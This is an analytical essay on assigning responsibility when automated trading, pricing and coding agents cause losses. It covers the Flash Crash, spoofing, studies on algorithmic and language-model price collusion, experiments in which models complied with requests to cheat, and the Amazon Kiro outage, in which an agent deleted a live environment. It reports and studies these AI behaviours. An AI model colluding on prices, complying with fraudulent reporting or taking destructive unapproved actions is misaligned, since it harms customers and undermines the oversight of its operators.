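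The crash of May 6, 2010 began in the E-mini, a futures contract that investors use to bet on the S&P 500 share index or to insure against its movements. Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated and published their explanation nearly five months later. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) centres on a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shareholdings by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce.

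The company gave the job to a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This target keeps the seller to a small share of the market, but volume also rises when nervous traders pass the same contracts back and forth. In an invented example, if 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If rapid reselling then doubled the volume, it would try to sell 9,000, although no new investors had arrived to buy them.

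The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed.

The regulators' staffs did not name the seller, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) cites the firm's earlier statement that it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market. Both claims may well be true whether or not its order set off the crash.

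Many people suspected high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells very quickly and rarely holds a large position for long. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using confidential records that identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They classified accounts by their behaviour over the three days before 6 May, then looked for a change on the day itself. High-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price movements in much the same way during the fall as before, but the pattern changed among slower intermediaries, which the paper calls market makers.

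The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts during the fall than long-term buyers bought, which is close to what the program alone sold. Without the program, the two sides would have roughly balanced if everyone else had traded the same way, but nobody knows whether they would have.

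None of this shows that the high-frequency traders were blameless. A firm that trades as usual can still help cause a crash when the market is fragile, and Kirilenko and colleagues avoid drawing causal conclusions because prices and traders' holdings affect each other. Their paper is also not independent support for the official account, because the regulators' staffs relied partly on an early version of it and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

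### The charge against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house. American authorities accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel, so that other traders would see supply or demand that didn't exist.

The CFTC (2015) alleged that Navinder Sarao had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program moved the orders with the market to keep them at least three or four price levels above the best offer, where other traders could see them but would hardly ever buy from them. On 6 May 2010, the program had run for more than two hours before the crash, displaying close to $200 million of sell orders. The CFTC said this contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the crash.

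In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tried to test the claim using the E-mini's order book, the list of orders waiting to trade, timed to the millisecond. They found the surplus of sell orders that the government described, far from the current price and growing in the hour before the crash. But on a sample of days, such surpluses had a tiny effect on later prices or none. They concluded that Sarao's orders were probably not a but-for cause of the crash, and that even if they were, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the result. In their view, the large sell order and the unsettled market were enough to explain the crash.

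According to the CFTC, Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days between 2010 and 2015. The Flash Crash happened on only one of them, so his orders were not enough to cause a crash by themselves, although they could have contributed on an afternoon when a huge seller was also in the market.

Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that another firm's program might have read the distant part of the order book and stopped buying because of the orders there. To check, an investigator would need the rules those programs followed, which the firms keep secret. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without Sarao's orders either. The dispute is over why other traders reacted as they did, and the complete order book records only what they did.

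They also found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, which neither official account had included. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system marked the trades as late, and prices began recovering immediately afterwards. The delay may have contributed to the crash by frightening traders away with stale prices, or the rush of trading may have overloaded the system and caused the delay. The five-second pause happened at almost the same moment as the late marking, so either could explain the recovery.

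Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to Fortune (2016), the charges included contributing to the 2010 flash crash. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the plea, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, describes thousands of spoof orders and at least $12.8 million in illicit gains but does not mention the crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

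His conviction therefore establishes that he manipulated the market, but leaves open whether he caused the crash. It would have been very little help to an investor who had sold Accenture shares at one cent and wanted to claim compensation.

### A faulty router and a bond market

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, and the cause was easy to find. Its engineers had installed new code on the router that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, but had missed one of eight servers, which kept running an obsolete function. While handling 212 small customer orders, the router sent out millions that no customer had placed. In 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies.

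The SEC found that internal emails had mentioned an error involving the router before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. It charged the firm with lacking adequate controls, such as a check that the orders leaving the router matched those that had entered it. Comparing the 212 orders that entered with the several million that left would also identify the router as the source of the problem, and the router belonged to Knight, which bore the loss.

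Between 9.33 and 9.45 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year U.S. government bond, the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, fell by 16 basis points (0.16 percentage points) and then rose back. Disappointing retail sales figures had appeared an hour earlier, but nothing new had happened at 9.33. Staff from the U.S. Treasury and four other agencies believed that such a large reversal without an obvious trigger was unprecedented in the bond market's recent history.

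The five agencies spent nine months on their analysis and had confidential data from both the bond and futures markets. The U.S. Treasury listed several contributing conditions: a change in investors' appetite for risk, a shrinking order book, and shifts in who was buying, selling and standing ready to trade. But the analysis, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, "did not reveal a clear, single cause of the price movement".

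| | Flash Crash, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 | Treasury market, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading explanation | One very large sell order in a fragile market | Old code on one server | Several conditions at once |
| Rival explanations | Spoofing; delayed price data | None of substance | No single cause to dispute |
| What investigators could inspect | Orders and accounts, but not other firms' programs | Orders, emails and the faulty program itself | Orders and trades, but not a culprit's program |
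| Who answered for it | Sarao, for spoofing | Knight, for weak controls | Nobody |

Investigators had an enormous amount of data in all three cases, but only Knight's loss began and ended inside one firm's system. They could compare that system's behaviour with an instruction, and switching off the router stopped the orders. The other two losses came from many programs reacting to one another, each perhaps working as its owner intended. An investigator can describe that kind of event in great detail without finding a part that failed.

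When a company's purchasing agent pays the wrong supplier, the case is closer to Knight's, because the invoice shows whom the agent should have paid. If fifty companies' agents all buy the same component at once and the price triples, no similar record shows what the price should have been.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

A loss can also build up over years without any event that would prompt an inquiry. If competing sellers stop undercutting one another, their customers pay too much on every purchase and may never notice.

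Economists have studied whether pricing software can learn to do this without instructions. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put programs in charge of competing sellers in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. For each combination of the last prices and a possible next price, the program stores an estimate of the profit that will follow, and after each round it revises the estimate:

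new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profit. A program with a δ of zero counts only the current round's profit. With a higher δ, it can learn that undercutting a rival raises profit for one round and then lowers it for several.

The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then climbed back to the high price. They had learned to punish undercutting, as human cartels do to stop members from breaking the agreement.

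The usual measure of the effect is the profit-gain index, which places the sellers' profit on a scale from full competition to a monopoly:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose each seller earns 0.31 per round, but would earn 0.22 under competition and 0.34 if all the sellers acted as a single monopolist. The index is (0.31 − 0.22) ÷ (0.34 − 0.22) = 0.75, which means the sellers have captured three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would bring.

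An economist running a simulation knows both ends of the scale because she wrote the rules of the market. In a real case, the sellers' costs are private, and the competitive profit is an estimate that the sellers' lawyers will contest. If the true competitive profit were 0.28, the same observed profit would give an index of 0.5, and if it were 0.30, the index would be 0.25. A high index also doesn't show how the sellers reached that profit.

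Language models make it easier to repeat the experiment with something like a commercial agent. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked models to set prices for competing sellers, giving them the price history and the notes the models had written in earlier rounds. The agents quickly reached high prices, and small changes in the wording of harmless-looking instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid starting a price war.

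Financial trading programs may also learn to collude. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders with private information about an asset. Each could profit by trading heavily on it, but heavy trading reveals the information and spoils the profit for everyone. The programs learned to hold back in two ways. When prices were fairly calm, they learned to punish any trader that traded too heavily. When prices were noisy, all of them stopped trading heavily after a few unlucky losses, and none went back to it.

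The noisy case is hard to investigate. The programs earn high profits because they share an error that happens to benefit them, and none would retaliate if another changed its behavior. To an outside observer, these profits could look the same as those of programs that had learned to punish such changes.

Agents that can write to each other may fix prices by explicit agreement. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported on a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 contacted its rivals and got them to agree on common prices. Such messages would be very useful evidence for a prosecutor, which is one reason why price coordination without communication is harder to deal with.

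### Does it happen outside simulations?

There are good reasons to doubt that the early experiments describe real shops. Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilise, and no retailer would accept the foolish prices they charged in the meantime. The simulated market also kept the same few sellers and the same customers throughout. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that programs which had learned to collude with one partner tended to stop when they met a partner trained separately, because they had learned the habits of a particular rival rather than a general way of cooperating.

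The argument that pricing algorithms need too much training time to learn to keep prices high is weaker for language models, which are already trained when deployed and can adjust within a conversation. Competitors may also use the same model, which makes their agents less likely to encounter unfamiliar behavior in each other. Language models do less to weaken the argument that high prices last only in stable markets, because a new seller, a change in costs or an impatient manager can still disrupt them.

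The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied them after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had softened competition between them. But the economists did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They never saw the programs. The result makes the danger of collusion credible, but it does not show that any particular pair of stations colluded or that their owners intended it.

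### Proof of agreement and proof of intent

Excellent evidence that two sellers' agents kept prices high would not be enough to prove price-fixing under American law. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement among competitors, a "meeting of the minds". Competitors who merely watch each other's prices and respond have not agreed to anything, and the law has long tolerated this among human sellers. If each firm separately bought a pricing agent and told it to maximise long-run profit, there is no agreement to prove, and each firm can deny, probably truthfully, that it fixed prices.

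Spoofing law has a similar gap. The offence is placing an order while intending to cancel it, but traders constantly cancel orders for honest reasons, such as a change in the price of a related share, so a cancelled order does not by itself prove spoofing. Sarao's program was good evidence of that intent because he had set it up to keep his orders where they would not trade, and his admission confirmed it.

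Suppose an operator tells a trading agent only to make money, and the agent discovers by trial and error that placing large orders and quickly withdrawing them moves the price in its favor. The exchange's records might look much like those of Sarao's orders. But the operator never intended to manipulate the price, and Mukherjee and Chang point out that an AI system has no guilty mind in the legal sense for a prosecutor to rely on. This is roughly Matthias's responsibility gap, except that the agent's unpredictability protects someone who profits from it.

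The protection has limits. An operator who notices the pattern and leaves the agent running can no longer claim not to have expected it. European market abuse rules also prohibit orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and a regulator can apply that test to an order's effect without proving intent. Cartel law has no equally simple test, because a rule against high prices as such would also penalize firms that charge more for a better product.

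Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts look for human fault in the agent's design. Courts would treat the goal the developer gave the agent as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as a measure of care. If the agent's logs had recorded a risk, courts would treat the developer as having known about it. The proposal works best where someone built in the harmful behaviour or ignored a warning. It is less useful against two profit-seeking agents that learned separately, since nearly every business aims to make money. Mukherjee and Chang accept that courts using their framework would find no fault where a reasonable developer could not have predicted the harm.

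### RealPage

The American government's main case about pricing software avoided much of this difficulty because the landlords shared a supplier, RealPage, whose software recommends rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords had given the software confidential information about leases and occupancy, and that the software used it to recommend rents to all of them. According to Mukherjee and Chang's summary of the complaint, landlords had to justify departing from a recommendation, and disagreements went to RealPage's "pricing advisors".

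The government's theory resembles an old kind of cartel in which competitors never meet but all deal with the same go-between. RealPage's contracts, data feeds and staff provide evidence that would be missing in a case involving two separately trained agents. In a private lawsuit over the same software, a federal court in Tennessee allowed tenants' claims about ordinary apartment buildings to go ahead. The court found it plausible that landlords who handed their pricing to a common decision-maker had made an unlawful agreement, but the tenants had yet to prove it.

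RealPage and the Justice Department settled on 24 November 2025. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that the company accepted a three-year monitor and limits on its use of non-public data. *United States*, a summary of the terms by the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that RealPage may train its models only on data at least 12 months old and may not report rental pricing for areas smaller than a state. Its software also may not accept recommended rents automatically unless the landlord has chosen that setting, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.

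RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement still needed a judge's approval after a 60-day public comment period (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). It did not affect the states' lawsuits or the Tennessee case, in which tenants had asked the court the month before to approve settlements worth about $142 million with dozens of landlords.

The agreement may well help future tenants more than a long trial would have, since it ends the exchange of recent data that the government objected to. But it did not establish whether RealPage fixed prices or how much the software added to anyone's rent. Another court would have to decide those questions. Companies may also respond to the terms by having each pricing agent learn only from public prices, which would leave less evidence of coordination if rents still rose.

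### What market audit trails record

After the Flash Crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator to build a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The database records the path of each order for American shares and listed options, from the customer through every broker and exchange until the order is completed or canceled. Firms report by the next morning. Before it existed, investigators had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers, all in different formats.

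The database would make another crash in share prices much easier to reconstruct. It would help less in tracing the origin of the 2010 crash, because it does not cover futures contracts such as the E-mini. It also identifies firms, accounts and customers, but contains little information about which program made a decision or why. In 2025, after years of complaints about privacy, the SEC stopped requiring firms to supply the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. Regulators can still ask a broker who is behind an account, so the change only adds a step to identifying a customer.

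MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, goes further by requiring a trading firm's records to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the decision to invest and for carrying out the order. If several were involved, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. This is a useful kind of agent identifier for a conventional trading program, because a regulator can ask the firm for the program's code and a list of recent changes.

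A regulator learns less from the number when it belongs to an AI agent. The agent may change its strategy through its notes or memory while keeping the same number, and a firm that runs an orchestrator with several agents under it has to choose which of them to name. Even a perfect identification would only establish who placed the orders, which the CFTC already knew in Sarao's case. Retail prices and rents don't pass through such a system, so anyone investigating RealPage or the German filling stations has to assemble the record themselves.

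Financial regulators have begun to address agents directly. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, and that they might collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending or knowing it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, raised concerns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and that reasoning over many steps could make their decisions difficult to trace. FINRA suggested that firms consider monitoring what agents can access and recording what they do, but it created no new duty to keep an agent's reasoning alongside its trades.

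## Who benefits when the cause stays unclear

If nobody can explain how the manufacturer lost $300,000, the software firm that supplied the agent may avoid a refund, and the manager who gave the agent access to the bank may avoid awkward questions. Both therefore have a motive to keep the cause unclear, but that doesn't prove that either did so. To prove it was deliberate, an investigator has to find evidence of a decision, such as an order to delete a log or a vague instruction from someone who normally gives precise ones.

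### Vague instructions and dishonest results

Dana, Weber and Kuang found in 2007 that people shared money less fairly when the situation let them avoid knowing, or hide, how their choice affected someone else. They called this "moral wiggle room". An AI agent can give its user similar wiggle room, because the user can ask for a result and leave the method to the agent.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so a participant who rolled a 2 could earn an extra four cents by reporting a 6. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

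| Who reported, and how participants instructed it | Participants, study 1 | Participants, study 2 | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| A machine, told which number to report for each roll | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on one of three sets of example reports | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| A machine, given a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

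The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a participant who moved it one notch was classed as a partial cheat. This probably makes the 15 per cent look more dramatic than it should. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

In the first study, participants had to use the method they were given. In the second, 205 of the 801 participants had to report for themselves, and the other 596 could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered. So people took advantage of vagueness when they had it but didn't seek it out. Questions about participants' moral emotions showed no clear pattern. Plausible deniability is a good explanation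 for the results, but a dial marked "maximize profit" may also have suggested to some people that cheating was allowed.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and recruited another 975 people to act as the human agents. The participants who wrote the instructions classified about a quarter of them as requests to cheat, with no clear difference between instructions for people and those for machines.

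The agents' responses differed much more. According to the accepted manuscript of Köbis and colleagues, three of the four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied with 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. In a second task, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money.

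These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The dial results are less likely to go out of date, because they measure what people asked for. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced compliance more than a general reminder about fairness did.

A clerk who refuses to falsify a payment prevents the fraud and can also testify about the request. A manager who uses an agent that complies faces neither obstacle. But as Köbis and colleagues point out, delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A manager can ask a clerk in person but usually has to type instructions to an agent. To deny responsibility later, he may need the log to be missing as well as the instruction to be vague.

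### Whom people blame

A vague instruction may also make other people more lenient. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments in which people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and caused financial losses. Participants rated how much they blamed the user and the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied which choices the user made and which the AI made.

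| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The user received almost the same blame for setting an open-ended goal as for setting no goal. Scores for causing the loss followed a similar pattern.

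Participants blamed the user even less when the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had still asked only for money, but their average blame dropped from 50 to 28. Participants didn't have to divide a fixed amount of blame, so the drop wasn't an artefact of the scoring. When Carro and Lagnado instead added a careless developer to the story, participants also judged the user less harshly, while their judgements of the AI barely changed. A company that presents its purchasing system as a long chain of models, tools and suppliers may therefore attract less blame than one that calls it "our payment software".

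The developer gained little from not knowing what its AI could do. In one version, the developer had learned from its tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In another, it had never run the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally responsible in both, but the user's instruction also differed between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge.

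The participants were British and American volunteers who answered questions online, and they knew from the story exactly what each party had done. Jurors would hear the other side's version and receive instructions on the law. The user in the story who asked only for money was apparently innocent. People might well be much harsher on someone who keeps an instruction vague on purpose, as a manager might after seeing the agent break the rules twice, but Carro and Lagnado didn't test this.

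### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon uses and sells. GeekWire summarises the report and Amazon's response.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December 2025, and that the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that, according to the newspaper, the tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. In both cases, the engineers could make the changes without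 a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon blamed the interruption on "user error, not AI error". In its public rebuttal, it said that a misconfigured role had allowed more access than it should have, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson also confirmed the interruption to Reuters. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in the company.

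Both accounts of the December outage can be largely true. Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, so it accepts that they were involved. In its rebuttal, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment. If Kiro did choose to and the access settings allowed it, the outage had two causes, much like the manufacturer's loss, in which one agent gave a wrong account number and another failed to check it.

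Amazon is right that bad access settings are dangerous with any tool, but this doesn't show how likely an engineer with the same permissions would have been to delete a working environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could support this by publishing how many changes people and agents make to live systems, and what share of each group's changes cause an outage.

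Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, so either an engineer approved the deletion or someone had set the tool to proceed without asking. "User error" is a fair description if an engineer read the request and approved it, but if nobody saw the request, the agent took the harmful step on its own and the error was in giving it that freedom. The senior employee's remark that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" supports the second version, but it comes from one unnamed person. Amazon's internal review of the outage should show which happened.

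After the outage, AWS made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems. This rule doesn't favour either account of the cause. According to The Decoder, it fits poorly with the claim of user error, but a company would sensibly add the same check after an engineer's permissions mistake.

Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer its version, since it sells these tools to other companies. The newspaper's sources may have motives too, but readers can't assess them without knowing who the sources are. The outage has also entered at least one public collection of AI incidents. Kiro made "unauthorized changes", according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026). This is misleading because the engineers had let Kiro make changes and the access settings allowed them. Researchers who use such entries to estimate how often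 agents exceed their authority would wrongly include this one.

### A deleted line about AI

A second dispute, in March 2026, comes closer to evidence of a choice. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting about the failures listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times said it had seen both versions, and Fortune (2026) says CNBC also reported the deletion.

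Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is true only if "cause" means the engineer's decision and not the advice behind it.

Somebody chose to delete the line, but the reason is unknown. An editor may have removed it because it was wrong, which would fit Amazon's statement that AI was involved in just one incident, or because it was embarrassing. The document's editing history and the records of the earlier incidents could help show which. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims, so the newspaper's initial account wasn't fully reliable either.

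### Different explanations for different audiences

A company may want to blame AI before one audience and deny the AI's role before another. If the software firm that supplied the purchasing agent is trying to sell it to other manufacturers, the firm will tell them that the agent works well and that the customer who lost $300,000 had given the agent too much access. If that customer sues, the firm may prefer to argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's choice of supplier, although California has barred defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy in this way.

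A firm can tell two audiences about different causes of the same loss without lying, because several things contributed to it. This tactic works best when the audiences don't compare what they were told. They might in a lawsuit, since the customer's lawyers can quote the sales material. Amazon's statements don't fit this pattern, because the company played down the role of AI throughout.

Blame can also fall on the employee closest to the system, even if that person had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, and the employee can similarly protect the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure.

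Suppose the manufacturer requires a clerk to approve every payment the agent proposes, and she receives 900 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves her 30 seconds for each. When one goes to the wrong supplier, the record shows her approval, and the company can call the loss a human error. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that many people would agree. When they reversed the roles in their story, so that an AI gave the order to hack banks and a person carried it out, participants gave the person about 87 points of blame and the AI 57. In the original version, where a person gave the order and the AI carried it out, the AI received only 47.

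Sometimes the clerk deserves the blame. If the screen had shown a warning that the account number didn't match the invoice, she could have stopped the payment in 30 seconds. An investigator should therefore find out what she could see and whether she could refuse a payment without getting into trouble for slowing the work.

The "user" in Amazon's phrase "user error" was one of its own engineers, who the company said had "broader permissions than expected". The engineer may not have set those permissions. Amazon didn't put all the blame on the engineer, though. It changed its review rules after the December outage, and in March it wrote that its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

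### The price of keeping quiet

Even a few hours of uncertainty can be worth money. In August 2013 the Shanghai brokerage Everbright Securities traded after an error in its own system but before disclosing the error to the market.

In a hypothetical case, a brokerage's faulty agent buys so many shares that an index rises by 5 per cent. Other investors assume that good news caused the rise, but the brokerage knows it was a fault and can sell to them before prices fall back. The brokerage might say that it only wanted to get rid of shares it had bought by mistake, but the buyers would still be paying prices that it knew were inflated by the error. These sales can be strong evidence that the brokerage acted deliberately, because exchanges record when each trade took place and investigators can compare that with when staff learned of the fault.

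Most companies that hide an agent's mistake simply hope to avoid the cost of admitting it. Let D be that cost, including compensation, lost customers and repairs. If the company conceals the mistake and somebody discovers it, the company pays D plus a penalty F. With a probability of discovery p, concealment costs p × (D + F) on average. This is less than D whenever

p < D ÷ (D + F)

If disclosure costs $10 million, and discovered concealment costs the same amount plus a $5 million penalty, concealment is cheaper on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 10 ÷ 15, or 67 per cent. A $40 million penalty lowers that threshold to 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. In general, disclosure is cheaper when the penalty exceeds D × (1 − p) ÷ p, where D is the cost of disclosure and p is the chance of discovery. With the same $10 million disclosure cost, the penalty has to exceed $90 million if the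 chance of discovery is 10 per cent, and $190 million if it is 5 per cent. Better tracing of agents raises the chance of discovery and so reduces the penalty that a regulator needs.

A third option is not to find out. A company that never investigates can't knowingly conceal anything, so it may escape the penalty even if somebody else later traces the loss to its agent. Its average cost is then only p × D. Suppose the chance of discovery is 30 per cent and the penalty for concealment is $40 million:

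| What the company does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Discloses the mistake | $10 million |
| Knows about it and conceals it | 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million |
| Never investigates | 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million |

The penalty is high enough that disclosing the cause costs the company less than concealing it, but never learning the cause costs even less. To change that, a regulator or court would also have to penalise the company for failing to keep records or look into the loss. By the same formula, that penalty would have to exceed about $23 million in this case.

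The calculation assumes that the company knows the odds and cares only about its average cost. A manager who expects to leave within a year may care only about discovery before then. Employees may raise the chance of discovery by talking to journalists, as some did at Amazon. An uninvestigated fault may also happen again and cost far more the second time.

Some companies disclose harm when they could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, told victims about intrusions they had not noticed. Perhaps the companies expected the facts to come out anyway, or cared more about their reputation for openness than about the consequences of admitting a fairly small harm. These examples don't show how often companies disclose, because successful concealments never become public.

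### When a government blames its own agent

Governments have traditionally denied covert operations by saying they had nothing to do with them. A government that says "our agent malfunctioned" instead admits that it ran the agent and denies only that anyone intended the harm. This excuse would be most useful after investigators had traced the agent to the government. To refute it, the victim would need the agent's instructions and logs, which the accused government would hold.

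The incidents of 2026 make it easier to believe a government that blames an attack on a malfunction, because agents really did attack outsiders without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, voluntarily disclosed that agents it was testing had done this and explained how it happened, so it wasn't using the malfunction as an excuse. People directed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so it wasn't a malfunction. A government that had successfully used a false excuse would be hard to identify, because the attack would have been recorded as an accident.

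A government that blames a malfunction has to admit that it lost control of its own system, and the victim can then demand compensation, the logs and proof that the agent has stopped. The excuse also becomes less believable each time the government uses it. If malfunctions struck at random and one in ten possible targets were useful to the government, three in a row would all hit useful targets only once in a thousand times. The chance is higher with real malfunctions, which aren't random, because an agent built to watch a rival's power grid is more likely to go wrong there than anywhere else.

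The victim may also want to accept a doubtful excuse, because it offers a way to avoid retaliating. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) shows how much could depend on that decision. It describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US government officials, took the roles of senior members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was responsible until the second half, set a week later, when they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control.

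The players favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

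The players saw that the United States could hardly prepare to confront China and work closely with it at the same time. An attacker could gain a lot by falsely claiming a malfunction, because a victim that believed the claim might share information about its networks with the government that had attacked them. Rejecting a true claim could be worse, since it might start a war over an accident. The players also identified measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

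The exercise was fictional, and its designers deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI. One of the four runs had only one current or former official among its 12 players. The players never had to decide whether to believe a government that blamed its own agent. The finding that the response depends on the suspect is still convincing, because it follows from the options themselves and not from how the players behaved.

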